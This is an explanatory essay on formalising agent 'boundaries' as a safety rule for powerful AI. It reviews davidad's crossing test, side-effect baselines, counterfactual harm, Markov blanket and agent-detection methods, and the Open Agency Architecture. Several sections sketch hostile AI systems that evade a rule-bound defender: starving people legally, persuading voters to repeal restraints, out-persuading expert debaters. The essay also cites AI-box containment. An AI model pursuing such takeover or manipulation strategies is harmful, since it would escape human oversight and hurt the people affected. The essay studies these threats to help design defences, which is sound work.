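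Giving someone free food that she would have bought anyway is probably not a crossing either, as long as she has the usual control over whether to accept it. Offering her a bad trade, knowing that she will take it because of an advertisement she has just seen, is "definitely not" a crossing, because the person making the offer exploits her tendencies but did not corrupt them.

Showing her the advertisement oneself is "maybe" a crossing. If it affects her decisions in a way that is typical of how people influence one another, S already predicts the effect and there is no crossing. An unprecedented superstimulus would be a crossing. Davidad calls the exception for typical influence a weak point of the concept, because existing advertising is already "pretty bad".

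Withholding a cure from a dying person is not a crossing, because he does not count failing to help as a counterfactual impact. Another reader asked whether this still held if the disease was about to violate the person's boundary and the cure would prevent it. Comparing withholding the cure with doing nothing gives the same answer, since the disease does the same thing in both cases.

Destroying all of someone's food sources without touching her is almost surely not a crossing. Davidad accepts this and says it is why designers must add a few constructive goals, such as supplying food and keeping the atmosphere hospitable.

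Sealing a house in concrete with the owner inside is probably a crossing, even though the concrete never touches her. People can normally walk to a nearby street when they decide to, and S relies on this. Once the concrete sets, her surroundings determine where she is, whatever she decides.

### What the act is compared with

If the person is already effectively imprisoned, however, davidad writes that adding more concrete causes no additional prediction error. This follows from the definition, since gap(b) is already high, but it means that whether adding the same amount of concrete counts as a crossing depends on whether the person was already imprisoned.

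Researchers studying how to prevent side effects from AI agents have tried several baselines, each with its own fault. One is the state of the world when the agent was switched on. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows that this baseline produces interference, in which the agent prevents changes it did not cause. For example, a defender with this baseline might stop people from moving house.

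Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This can lead to offsetting. In the same paper, an agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Suppose a hostile system seals a woman in her house with concrete on Monday and the defender cuts her out on Tuesday. If the defender seals her in again on Wednesday, it only restores what would have happened without it, so under this baseline its act is not a crossing.

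A third option, the stepwise baseline, compares each act with doing nothing at that moment, so sealing her in again counts as a crossing. But *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that this also removes useful offsetting, so an agent that opened a door on its way to the shop has no reason to shut it again. Likewise, if the defender sealed the house by mistake on Monday, leaving the woman inside on Tuesday does not count as a new crossing.

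*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that doing nothing is not always safe either. If the defender is driving a moving lorry, doing nothing means a crash. Davidad's remarks on the cure and the concrete suggest that he means something like the stepwise baseline. That baseline gives the defender the least reason to undo a rescue, but the defender would also need a duty to undo its own crossings.

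### Two accounts of harm and a set of golf clubs

The same problem arises in formal work on harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what a person got with what she would have got if the agent had taken a chosen default action. The harm is the average of

max(0, U(default) − U(actual)),

where U is how good the outcome is for her. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, so 80 per cent survive. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent, so 80 per cent survive again. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody. The second harms the one patient in ten who would have recovered untreated and dies of the drug. Survival rates alone cannot show this difference.

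*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An act harms someone if she ends up below that level and the act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. When testing for causation, one may hold other facts fixed while changing the act.

Both papers discuss a man who considers giving a friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, but most people would say that he failed to benefit, not that anyone harmed him. Richens and colleagues get this result by making "no gift" the default action, while Beckers and colleagues make "no clubs" the default level. If the friend had paid for the clubs in advance, or were a caddy who received a set every season, both defaults and both verdicts would change.

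Richens and colleagues then add a robber. Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a club. Alice doesn't know this, has no obligation to give Bob her clubs, and keeps them. Eve robs him. If the default action is "no gift", Alice has done no harm. If the test instead uses a default level of well-being, that level must be above Bob's condition after the robbery for Eve to count as having harmed him. But Alice could also have caused a better outcome, so the test counts her as having harmed him too.

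If the default is to do nothing, a defender in Alice's place may let the robbery happen. If the default is a level of well-being, the defender does harm whenever it fails to prevent a harm it could have prevented, so a ban on harm becomes a duty to defend everybody. Designers who want a restraint should therefore prefer a default action, which is close to what davidad chose. Beckers and colleagues object that on this view the default action can never be harmful, even when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a fatal allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the question can be asked again with "no treatment" as the default. Neither paper provides a general method for choosing a default, so the defender's designers would have to make that choice.

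Davidad's test as stated also misses harm when two attackers are each ready to do the same thing. If two hostile systems are each ready to seal the same house, neither increases the prediction error compared with a baseline in which the other seals it. Similarly, if Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have, Bob is no worse off than he would have been without Alice. Both accounts can still find harm in this case by ignoring the effect of Alice's theft on Eve.

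Holding everyone else's conduct fixed could repair this, but it fails to separate two cases that Richens and colleagues describe. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob before a more skilled thief can take $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The causal equations are identical, yet most people judge the acts differently. Both acts count as harmful if others' conduct is held fixed, and neither does if it is allowed to vary. A defender that crosses a boundary to prevent a worse crossing therefore cannot tell from the causal model alone which kind of case it is in.

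Counterfactual comparisons can also conflict with one another. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, rank six outcomes of tuberculosis from 1 (death) to 6 (complete cure) and imagine three options:

| | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one patient in six, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half the patients, 5 for the other half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five patients in six, 6 for the rest |

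At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. An agent that accepts any change that helps at least as many people as it harms, and then treats the result as its new baseline, can reach a position in two steps that it would have rejected in one. Sawant and Stensrud would compare average utilities instead, but that brings back the utility function that Critch hoped to avoid. Davidad's gap is already an average, so it cannot cycle in this way, but it can still grow if the defender tolerates a small increase at every step.

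### Harms that cross nothing

A similar verdict on food supplies appears in the comments under *Protecting agent boundaries* (Lakin, 2024). A reader pointed out that someone who empties your local supermarkets starves you without doing anything to your boundary, and that one could wipe out humanity by blocking out the sun. Lakin answered that emptying the supermarkets probably violates the farmer's boundary, though not the customer's, and that blocking the sun could be a violation.

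The appeal to the farmer works only against theft. A hostile system with enough money could buy the harvest with every farmer's agreement and let it rot. The people who starve would have lost nothing they owned. S would predict their deaths, since a model of typical people includes the effects of starvation.

It is less clear whether blocking sunlight counts as a crossing. Its first effects reach people through ordinary channels, as darkness and rising food prices. Extreme cold might later fall outside the conditions in which S works and so count as a crossing. But the verdict would then depend on how people die. Like an empty supermarket, a slower dimming that ruined harvests without freezing anyone would not count.

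Thomas Cederborg, an independent writer on alignment, described a harm that leaves no physical trace on its victim. In a comment under Lakin's first post, he imagines that Bob wants to hurt Steve and knows him well. Bob has an AI create and hurt minds that Steve would care about, without telling Steve. Nothing crosses Steve's boundary, and the AI needs no information from inside it because Bob's memories are enough. If the new minds are also protected parties, hurting them may cross their own boundaries, so the example depends partly on whom the defender recognises as an agent. It still shows that a person can care about things outside what the test measures about her.

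Some influences enter with the victim's cooperation. One participant in the discussion of Lakin's post noted that cells let many viruses in without the membrane being broken, and asked how this differs from taking in nutrients if one can't refer to preferences. With a fixed S, one could answer that an infected cell stops behaving like a typical cell and a fed one does not, but this distinguishes the two only by what happens afterwards. Persuasion raises the same difficulty for minds.

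### How much conversation can do

When davidad called advertising a weak point, it was uncertain whether AI systems could out-argue skilled people. The best evidence now comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the political experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something neutral.

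The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. In another experiment, professional canvassers and an AI each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence.

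The AI influenced people entirely through what they read, the channel that davidad's test treats as normal. A fixed S would register only the part of this influence that exceeds ordinary human persuasion. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. If S predicts 34 per cent, the figure for the most successful human group, its error on the AI's conversations is about 0.06 bits per person. If S predicts 24 per cent, the error is about 0.2 bits. The earlier example of a boundary that leaks one time in ten had an infiltration of 0.052 bits, so any tolerance loose enough for real skin and walls might also allow an error of 0.06 bits. Yet even compared with the most successful human group, the AI won over 14 more people per hundred opponents, enough to change the result of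 many votes.

The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, although the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable by then. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody lost control of their judgement. The AI had a measurable advantage over experts, but its messages were not irresistible, as the word "superpersuasion" might suggest. The study did not test what happens when a system talks to the same person every day.

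Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its messages. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. This suggests a practical way to define the "operating conditions" that davidad mentions, since a defender could measure message length and response time. But a limit on speed only brings the system down to the level of an elite debater, and a hostile system could run a million such debaters at once.

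### Duties, silence and the choice of goals

Davidad's reply to starvation is the short list of positive duties. The list works fairly well when supermarkets have been emptied, because a defender can grow and distribute food without crossing anyone's boundary. It works less well when somebody has blocked the sun with a shade, because restoring the light means removing the shade, so the duty conflicts with the owner's boundary. A short list may be enough for bodily needs, but it is harder to see how one would protect the minds that Steve cares about.

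To prevent harmful persuasion, davidad suggests forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with humans at all. Human-level AIs in a sealed environment would inspect each proposed action and reject any that they could meaningfully interpret as a message. This would remove most of the danger of the defender manipulating people, but it would also prevent the defender from warning them, and warnings are one of the few forms of defence that intrude on nobody. The ban would also restrain only the systems that obey it, so a hostile system would keep talking to the hundreds of millions of people who, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, already talk to chatbots every week.

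He also mentions a criterion for deception from a writer called Mariven, but notes that it requires modelling human mental states as beliefs about the world, which is not entirely accurate. Even a perfect test for deception would leave much of the gap open. In the persuasion experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. A system could therefore persuade people very effectively with only true claims, by choosing which ones to make and making a great many of them.

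Cederborg thinks that patching holes one at a time cannot work against a capable adversary. He compares it with trying to keep a clever AI in a box by fixing every weakness that humans can find, when the AI can find others. Steve is not safe from an AI that wants to hurt him, even if it avoids piercing his membrane. Cederborg therefore argues that protection must begin earlier, when the AI acquires its goals, and that Steve's membrane has to include the decision about which preferences concerning Steve the AI adopts.

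Under *coherent extrapolated volition*, an AI would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Cederborg argues that in one version of this scheme, a small group who believe that heretics deserve eternal torture could dominate the result. To guard against this, he would give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. This extends the membrane over the AI's choice of goals rather than over outcomes, so everyone can have such influence without contradiction. For example, two people who want incompatible things done to the same monument can each influence the AI's preferences about herself, even though they cannot both control the monument.

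Cederborg presents this condition as necessary but not sufficient. It leaves a large gap because it does not rule out an AI that blocks the sun to collect energy, which needs no preference about Steve. The condition also applies only to AIs whose makers accept it. It could help ensure that a defender does not start out malicious, but it does nothing about a hostile system that somebody else has already built. It also loses much of the original appeal of boundaries, which was to make a powerful AI safe without first settling what it should want.

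### Too narrow or too wide

Another commenter under Lakin's post generalized from these examples. The commenter suspected that, for any definition of a membrane, it is easy to describe simple ways to torture or destroy the agent without piercing it, to show that the definition is unworkable when other agents have similar membranes, or both. For example, someone could declare that his membrane is the whole state he lives in, but then everyone else there would be piercing it constantly. The word "membrane" would add nothing, leaving only a theory of implied consent.

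Widening the definition step by step gives some support to this:

- If the boundary is the body, a hostile system can steal all the food.
- If it includes property, the system can buy the food.
- If it includes a secure supply of food, water and sunlight, the system can still talk people into giving up what protects them.
- If it includes protection from anything that changes their minds more than usual, it forbids some books and a good many teachers.
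- If it includes everything they care about, two people with incompatible wishes for one monument already violate each other's boundaries.

The examples do not prove that every definition must fail. A reader objected that the commenter had offered no argument covering all possible membranes, and another participant only conjectured that somebody could prove a similar result. The dilemma also assumes that one definition must cover every harm. The law against assault is useful even though it does not cover hoarding grain, because other laws deal with hoarding. Davidad similarly combines a narrow boundary with a few separate duties, which avoids the dilemma to the extent that the duties remain few.

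The comparison with law is less reassuring when the adversary is very capable. Laws with gaps work tolerably well because most people don't look for them, and legislators can close a gap after someone uses it. A hostile system may search for gaps all the time, and a gap that lets it block sunlight may be fatal the first time it is used.

### A hostile system that gives no trigger

*«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) quotes a February 2023 post in which davidad described a "night watchman" that could credibly threaten force. He thought that perhaps all it should do was defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. Such a defender would use the test both to determine what it may not do and to detect when someone else has done something that calls for a response. A missed harm is worse in the second use, because a hostile system that knows the rules has every reason to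 stay within them. A well-designed defender would have no particular reason to buy up the harvest, even though the rules would allow it.

For example, a hostile system might earn money legally, buy the companies that make medicines and computer chips, and persuade voters in millions of ordinary conversations to repeal the laws that restrain it. A defender waiting for a crossing would see only sales and speech. The defender could act earlier if it predicted a crossing, but some plans never need one. In *Protecting agent boundaries*, Lakin says that every piercing requires a threat, a collision between the threat and the victim, and a failure of the victim's defences. The hostile system's plan involves no collision. When a reader asked Lakin what counts as a threat in general, he was unsure how to define it.

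The defender can still do anything the test permits its opponent to do, such as buying grain before the hostile system does or bidding for the same companies. Lakin also proposes strengthening potential victims with better encryption, or with AI assistants that screen what people read for manipulation. None of these measures requires a trigger. Encryption is the safest, since it gives its owner no way to attack anyone. A screening assistant is riskier because whoever controls it decides what reaches a person's senses, and a quiet change in what it lets through would probably not count as a crossing under the test.

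These permissions apply whether or not there is a hostile system to oppose. A defender allowed to corner the grain market to keep it from an attacker is also allowed to corner it for other purposes, and the boundary rule alone does not protect anyone else from this. If designers forbid the defender to buy, bid or speak, they protect bystanders from it, but the attacker can still use those methods. If they allow the defender to use force against systems that have crossed no boundary, they need another way to define a hostile system.

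## How protected agents are located in a model of the world

To check an action in advance, the defender needs a *world model*, a formal model of causes and effects for working out what the action would do. A rule against crossing boundaries has no meaning in this model until somebody marks which variables belong to which person. The examples so far skipped this step. The night clerk example, for instance, treated her mind, her telephone and the town as already separate. A detailed world model might instead list temperatures, forces and voltages for billions of small regions of space, without marking which regions make up the clerk.

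### A grasshopper that can jump either way

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski (2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that a Markov blanket cannot follow anything that moves unpredictably. In a causal graph where each node is the physical state of one small region at one moment, a blanket is a fixed set of nodes. Lakin's summary of the argument, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, uses the example of a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. A blanket that covers both landing places also encloses empty air, and one that covers neither no longer contains the grasshopper after the jump. Observing which way it hopped doesn't help, because the blanket is defined by the model's probabilities before any observation.

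Only something that stays still or follows a predictable path can have a blanket of this kind, but nearly everything we would call an agent responds to stimuli. A defender would constantly face this problem because it has to check its plans before it acts. If it is considering demolishing a warehouse, for example, the rule must protect the watchman whichever room he is in, without treating every room as part of him.

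Demski points out that whoever builds a model with a single node for the watchman at each moment, wherever he goes, has already found the watchman, so the Markov blanket isn't needed to find him.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a blanket need not be a set of nodes. Any quantity that one can compute from the state of the world will do, as long as knowing it makes the inside independent of the outside. The grasshopper's surface temperature is such a quantity:

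surface temperature = T(left) if the grasshopper is on the left, T(right) if it is on the right.

This value is a valid variable even though no single region always carries it. Demski accepted the point and marked his post "no longer endorsed". Critch's definition already allowed such variables, since each of his four parts can be any feature that the state of the world determines.

The formula still contains the condition "if the grasshopper is on the left", and someone has to specify how to tell whether it is. Wentworth himself said that the simplest version of the idea does not cover where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that one can know that certain skin readings form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. That is true for someone who is given the readings, but a designer writing the formula needs a way to recognise skin in every possible state of the world.

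According to Demski, Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" by the reply but thought that it raised further questions. One is about causation. Critch's approach requires knowing which variables carry influence into the agent and which carry it out, and a quantity computed from other variables may not have a clear place in a causal graph. For example, one can raise the grasshopper's surface temperature by heating the air around it or by scaring it into a sunny spot. Both interventions set the variable to the same value, but they affect the grasshopper differently. A commenter suggested building a simplified causal model in which each intervention matches interventions in the detailed one. This might work, but it would require a reliable way to translate between a physical description of the world and a description in terms of people.

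### Blankets in models and edges in the world

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, a philosophy paper by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, raises a more general objection. It distinguishes "Pearl blankets", named after Judea Pearl, which are properties of a statistical model and tools for its users, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the real edges of organisms. The paper argues that the success of the statistical tool doesn't support the claim about organisms. Anyone who wants real edges has to add premises about what counts as a thing, and the conclusion then depends mostly on those premises.

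This objection is hard to dismiss because so many things have blankets. In a model where each small region affects only its neighbours, every region at every moment has a blanket, made up of the regions around it and those just before and after it in time. Even a thimbleful of air in the middle of a room has one, so having a blanket doesn't set a person apart from anything else.

Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, answers that Bruineberg and colleagues underestimate how far blankets are the actual boundaries of systems, and that we need not regard them as mere tools. One could also answer that a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to give each agent a single boundary, and that extra assumptions can be reasonable without being part of the mathematics.

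For a safety rule, the second answer seems more useful. A defender needs a model that correctly predicts what would hurt organisms, not a true metaphysics of them, and a Pearl blanket in a good model may be enough. The drawback is that whoever picks the variables helps decide what the rule protects. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that two reasonable choices of causal variables can disagree about whether a system contains an agent at all. In the night clerk example, her notebook counted as part of her inside, so altering it at night would cross her boundary. A modeller could just as reasonably put the notebook in the environment, where altering it only changes what she will read in the morning. A defender that builds its own world model makes this choice itself.

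### Letting the labels move

A program that searches for boundaries has to choose among an enormous number of them and let them move. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to do both. They work within Friston's theory, but they accept that a Markov blanket alone shows only one possible way to divide a system. They add Occam's razor as a premise and prefer the division that gives the simplest description of how everything moves.

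The data are measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. Behind them, the algorithm assumes three groups of hidden variables: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the inside. From one step to the next, apart from constants, they change as follows:

s′ = A₁s + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃s + A₄b + A₅z + noise

z′ = A₆b + A₇z + noise

The equation for the environment, s, does not include the inside, z, and the equation for z does not include s, so the two can affect each other only through the boundary, b. Each element also has a label, S, B or Z, that determines which group drives its measurements. The label can change over time, but an element cannot go from outside to inside without first belonging to the boundary. The model can therefore handle the grasshopper's jump, because the same patch of air can be outside before the jump,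 inside after it and outside again later.

The algorithm fits the model by repeating three steps. It estimates the labels from its current guess at the hidden variables, uses those labels to improve the guess, and then adjusts the constants in the equations. Beck and Ramstead repeated each fit at least ten times and kept the result with the best score, which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. They needed an approximate method because finding blankets exactly is intractable for large systems, even when nothing moves.

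They tested the method on four simulations. In Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls, an older method with fixed labels always chose the middle ball as the object. The new one usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that existed only during collisions, when a ball briefly picked up speed. It also often produced a second labelling, in which the still balls were the boundary, a ball swinging on one side was the object and a ball swinging on the other was the environment. Both labellings match ways people see the toy, but a rule against disturbing the object would protect different balls under each.

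With the burning fuse, the algorithm trained on 200 simulated flames. It labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary, and it stopped labelling an object when the flame went out. Some runs instead picked out the burnt part of the fuse, but they scored worse. In the third simulation, a single point moved chaotically between two regions. The algorithm labelled it "object" in one region and "environment" in the other, so the label marked a phase of the point's behaviour rather than a distinct thing.

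The simulated cell is the closest of the four to a living creature. Particles that attract and repel one another gathered into a nucleus and a membrane, and the membrane later grew rotating arms. The algorithm was allowed up to eleven objects and found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It never grouped the membrane and nucleus together as one cell, and it gave the membrane a new identity when its shape changed. Eight particles kept switching between nucleus, membrane and the space between. This is a reasonable description of the physics, but a method for locating protected agents has to identify an agent as the same one while it grows.

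Beck and Ramstead say that their algorithm divides systems sensibly but "cannot be relied upon for prediction". It treats any departure from its linear equations as noise, and without new data its labels soon drift towards uniform uncertainty. This is a serious limitation for a defender, which has to know where people's boundaries would be in possible futures. The tested version also has a single undivided boundary, so it shares the drawback of Lakin's simpler diagram.

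Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adds human requirements to the same algorithm. His subject is product design, where the most natural surface in the data may not be the one that makes a cup work. Each requirement adds a penalty

w × max(0, |φ − τ| − ε),

where φ is a property that the model predicts for the boundary, τ is its target value, ε is the error allowed and w is the weight of the requirement. If the data are weak, the requirements mostly determine what kind of boundary the algorithm finds, and if the data say nothing, they determine it completely. The work is a proof of concept on simulated objects. For protecting people, a designer could similarly require that a boundary enclose a whole body and reject the answer that splits a cell into five. In doubtful cases, the designer's requirement would then be drawing the boundary, much as Bruineberg and colleagues would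 expect.

### Testing whether something adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. This criterion doesn't rely on finding boundaries, since flames and rolling stones have moving boundaries but aren't agents. A stone that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water as well as any plumber could, but it doesn't meet the criterion because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

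The simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse has time to learn this, the two probabilities of getting the cheese swap and the mouse goes left.

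The procedure turns this into a series of experiments:

1. Give every ordinary variable a partner, called its *mechanism*, that sets how it responds to its causes. For the mouse's choice, the mechanism is its decision rule. For its position, it is the chance of slipping, and for its reward, the chance that the cheese is on the right.
2. Hold everything fixed except two variables, change one of them and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow. The mouse's decision rule responds both to the ice and to the cheese.
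3. Cut each variable off from its own effects and repeat the test. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the floor is, so position was only a means. Its response to the cheese itself survives, because nothing further depends on it.
4. Check that the response disappears when the mouse's choice has no effects. This shows that the mouse was adapting for the sake of those effects.
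5. Label a variable as a decision if its mechanism passes these tests as the one that responds, and as a goal if its mechanism is the one responded to. Decisions and goals that these arrows connect belong to one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right agents under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent acts optimally whatever the experimenter changes. Their examples are small diagrams worked through on paper. The procedure gives sensible results for the mouse and for a system with no agents, and it corrects some earlier analyses of machine-learning systems. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, however, it wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent. This error would be awkward for a defender, since a good assistant is supposed to share its user's goals.

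The modeller again chooses the variables. If a model leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. It finds two agents in a detailed model of one common kind of learning program, one that acts and one that predicts rewards, but only one agent in a coarser model of the same program. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write the same causal model with or without mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. The paper replaces the yes-or-no test with a continuous measure of how far a system pursues goals. Designers who used this measure would have to choose a score above which a system deserves protection.

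These experiments would also be hard to run on people. To find out whether a man values his salary for its own sake, an experimenter would have to make the money useless, tell him so and see whether he still worked for it. This would cut his actions off from their effects, which is close to the reason davidad's test counts sealing a house in concrete as a boundary crossing. A defender would therefore have to run the experiments inside its world model, and the results would be only as accurate as the model's predictions about people who had never faced such changes.

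The test also leaves out some of those whom designers most want to protect, such as a patient under anaesthetic. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed, and the patient cannot do this until she wakes up.

### What newer methods have found

Statistical methods for finding Markov blankets have continued to improve. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) describes an algorithm that starts from one target variable, adds candidates until they include its whole blanket, and then removes the unnecessary ones. This can help once someone has specified the target, which is the difficult part for a defender.

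In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Gunnar Zarncke looks for a method that can find agents in raw, unlabelled data without being told what an agent looks like, because a powerful agent may not resemble anything familiar. He considers it more dangerous to miss an agent than to identify one that isn't there. This is sensible for someone watching for threats, who can investigate a false alarm. But a defender that must stay out of every agent it identifies has fewer actions available after each false alarm, and it could hardly act at all if it counted every flame and thermostat as a protected party.

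None of these methods has yet been shown to locate a person or a working AI system in realistic data. Beck and Ramstead used simulations, as did Possati, and Kenton and colleagues used diagrams. Ordinary image-recognition software is good at finding people in photographs, but it learns from pictures that humans have labelled.

Davidad's plan is closer to the image-recognition approach. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he says he mainly expects humans to help create the list of things in the world model. Identifying which of them have boundaries could then be a layer of interpretation on top. An algorithm would therefore not have to find humans from scratch. The model would still have to track each person through every future it covers, but the people to track would be specified at the start.

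### Cells, people, families and states

Even a perfect search for boundaries would find some nested inside others. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) notes that an organism has Markov blankets around its cells and organs as well as its whole body. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) extends this nesting from brains and organisms to communities, and adds that blankets can grow and shrink as agents interact. Boundaries can also partly overlap, as when a woman belongs to both a family and a company. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) points out that people extend their thinking into their surroundings and share agency across social networks, which makes even an individual's boundary uncertain.

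These boundaries often conflict. Chemotherapy destroys millions of bounded, self-maintaining cells to save the person they are part of. A social worker who removes a beaten child from his home crosses the family's boundary to protect the child's. A state that stops its citizens from leaving may be defending its own boundary by violating theirs. If the defender had to minimise the total number of crossings and every bounded system counted equally, the tens of trillions of cells in one body would outweigh the person.

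So the rule needs priorities among levels, which the definition of a boundary doesn't supply. Davidad agreed, as a first approximation, that he means the boundaries of "moral patients", beings whose treatment matters for their own sake. These are mainly humans, to some degree plants and animals, and perhaps nations and institutions. This ranks the person above both the cell and the state on ethical grounds, but it leaves open how much weight a nation or a forest should have.

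### Using the boundaries that the law already draws

Law and custom already settle where the edges of property and municipalities run, and Evan Miyazono suggests that a defender could start from the boundaries that a country protects. He thinks this would make the system easier to introduce, because its builders wouldn't have to derive a new set of rules from mathematics and then explain why it enforces only some of the existing ones. He expects the natural boundaries to be enough for most questions about preserving life, but he lists some that they may not settle:

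- When does a fetus or baby get a boundary of its own?
- If the body's boundary exists to keep its metabolism going, is euthanasia always a violation?
- How much of a toxin can one person give another? Everyone breathes out carbon dioxide, and many people serve wine.

Legislators and courts have long answered questions like these, and they can rule that a person under anaesthetic is still the same person, which the detection algorithms cannot establish. But legal boundaries vary between countries, so a defender that works across borders would need to know whose law applies. Legal boundaries can also be terribly wrong, as when the law treated some people as property. A hostile system could also persuade voters to change them, whereas the physical boundary of a body is harder to change. Designers might therefore permanently fix the boundaries of living human bodies and leave those of property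 and territory to the law, although any mistake in the fixed boundaries would then be permanent too.

### Hostile systems have boundaries too

The methods for locating boundaries and agents do not depend on what the agents want. They would therefore also identify a capable hostile AI, which already has a boundary under Critch's definition.

Suppose such a system runs on rented servers. Its memory and internal calculations are its viscera, the data it receives are its passive boundary, and the commands it sends are its active boundary. It encrypts its storage and makes backups, so it maintains the separation that Critch's definition requires. If it moves to another server, its pattern continues while the material changes, as with the flame. A search with moving labels is designed to follow such patterns.

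It would probably also pass the test for agency. Kenton and colleagues say that a program's learned policy is generally not an agent by their definition if it is frozen after training, because it won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. But an attacker that reads about a repaired security flaw and switches to another one does adapt, even if nobody has retrained it, and an attacker that couldn't do this would be much easier to stop.

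These methods are therefore useful for finding hostile systems, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues and Zarncke intended. But they can't be used to determine whether a system they find should be treated as an enemy or a protected party. Using a graded measure to decide how much protection each system gets would make this problem worse, because the AI may pursue its goals more consistently than a human does and could therefore score higher than its victims.

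Designers can keep a hostile AI from counting as a protected agent by adding a list of protected parties or a rule that excludes machines, but they have to justify either one on moral or legal grounds. Raising the required level of self-maintenance or goal-directedness won't work, because it would exclude infants and unconscious patients long before it excluded a capable hostile AI.

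## How the constraint is imposed on a planning system

Designers who have a list of protected parties and a test for crossings still have to make a planner obey the rule. Davidad proposed the Open Agency Architecture, which separates three jobs: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* gives as a precedent MuZero, a game-playing program that plans using a model it has learned. Eric Drexler, who describes a similar open agency model, argues that merging planning, decisions, action and auditing into one opaque process would have significant drawbacks and would only seem simpler. The separation also suits a safety rule because people can inspect a plan before it is carried out.

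### From a world model to an action

Suppose several governments want an AI to repair the control software of a country's power stations within a year. In davidad's architecture, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Build a world model. AI services propose mathematical models of the stations, the grid and the people who depend on them, and human experts review each piece, much as programmers review one another's code. The model describes what would happen, not what should. Some of the services look for histories that the model allows but that would surprise a human, since these may reveal mistakes.
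2. State the forbidden features. Other AI services help people to write down what they want in the language of the model. Here the list might include any crossing of the boundary of a patient on a ventilator. Some services look for histories that satisfy everything on the list and that people would still hate.
3. Search for a plan. A learning algorithm trains policies, which are rules for choosing actions, inside a simulator that deliberately shows it the ways each policy could go wrong. A separate program works out how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and picks a compromise.
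4. Verify the plan. A checking algorithm proves a limit on the chance that the policy breaks the specification. Powerful AI may help find the proof, but it can only affect how long the check takes, not whether the answer is correct.
5. Act. The stakeholders read reports on the plan and on what would happen without it, and decide whether to go ahead. The approved policy then hands out narrow tasks to other policies that run for a short time.

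The search in step 2 is the architecture's best protection against the gaps in the crossing test. For example, it could find the case of the hostile buyer who lets the harvest rot, and the designers could then add a duty to keep people fed. But the search only helps if the services that look for loopholes are about as good at finding them as the planner is.

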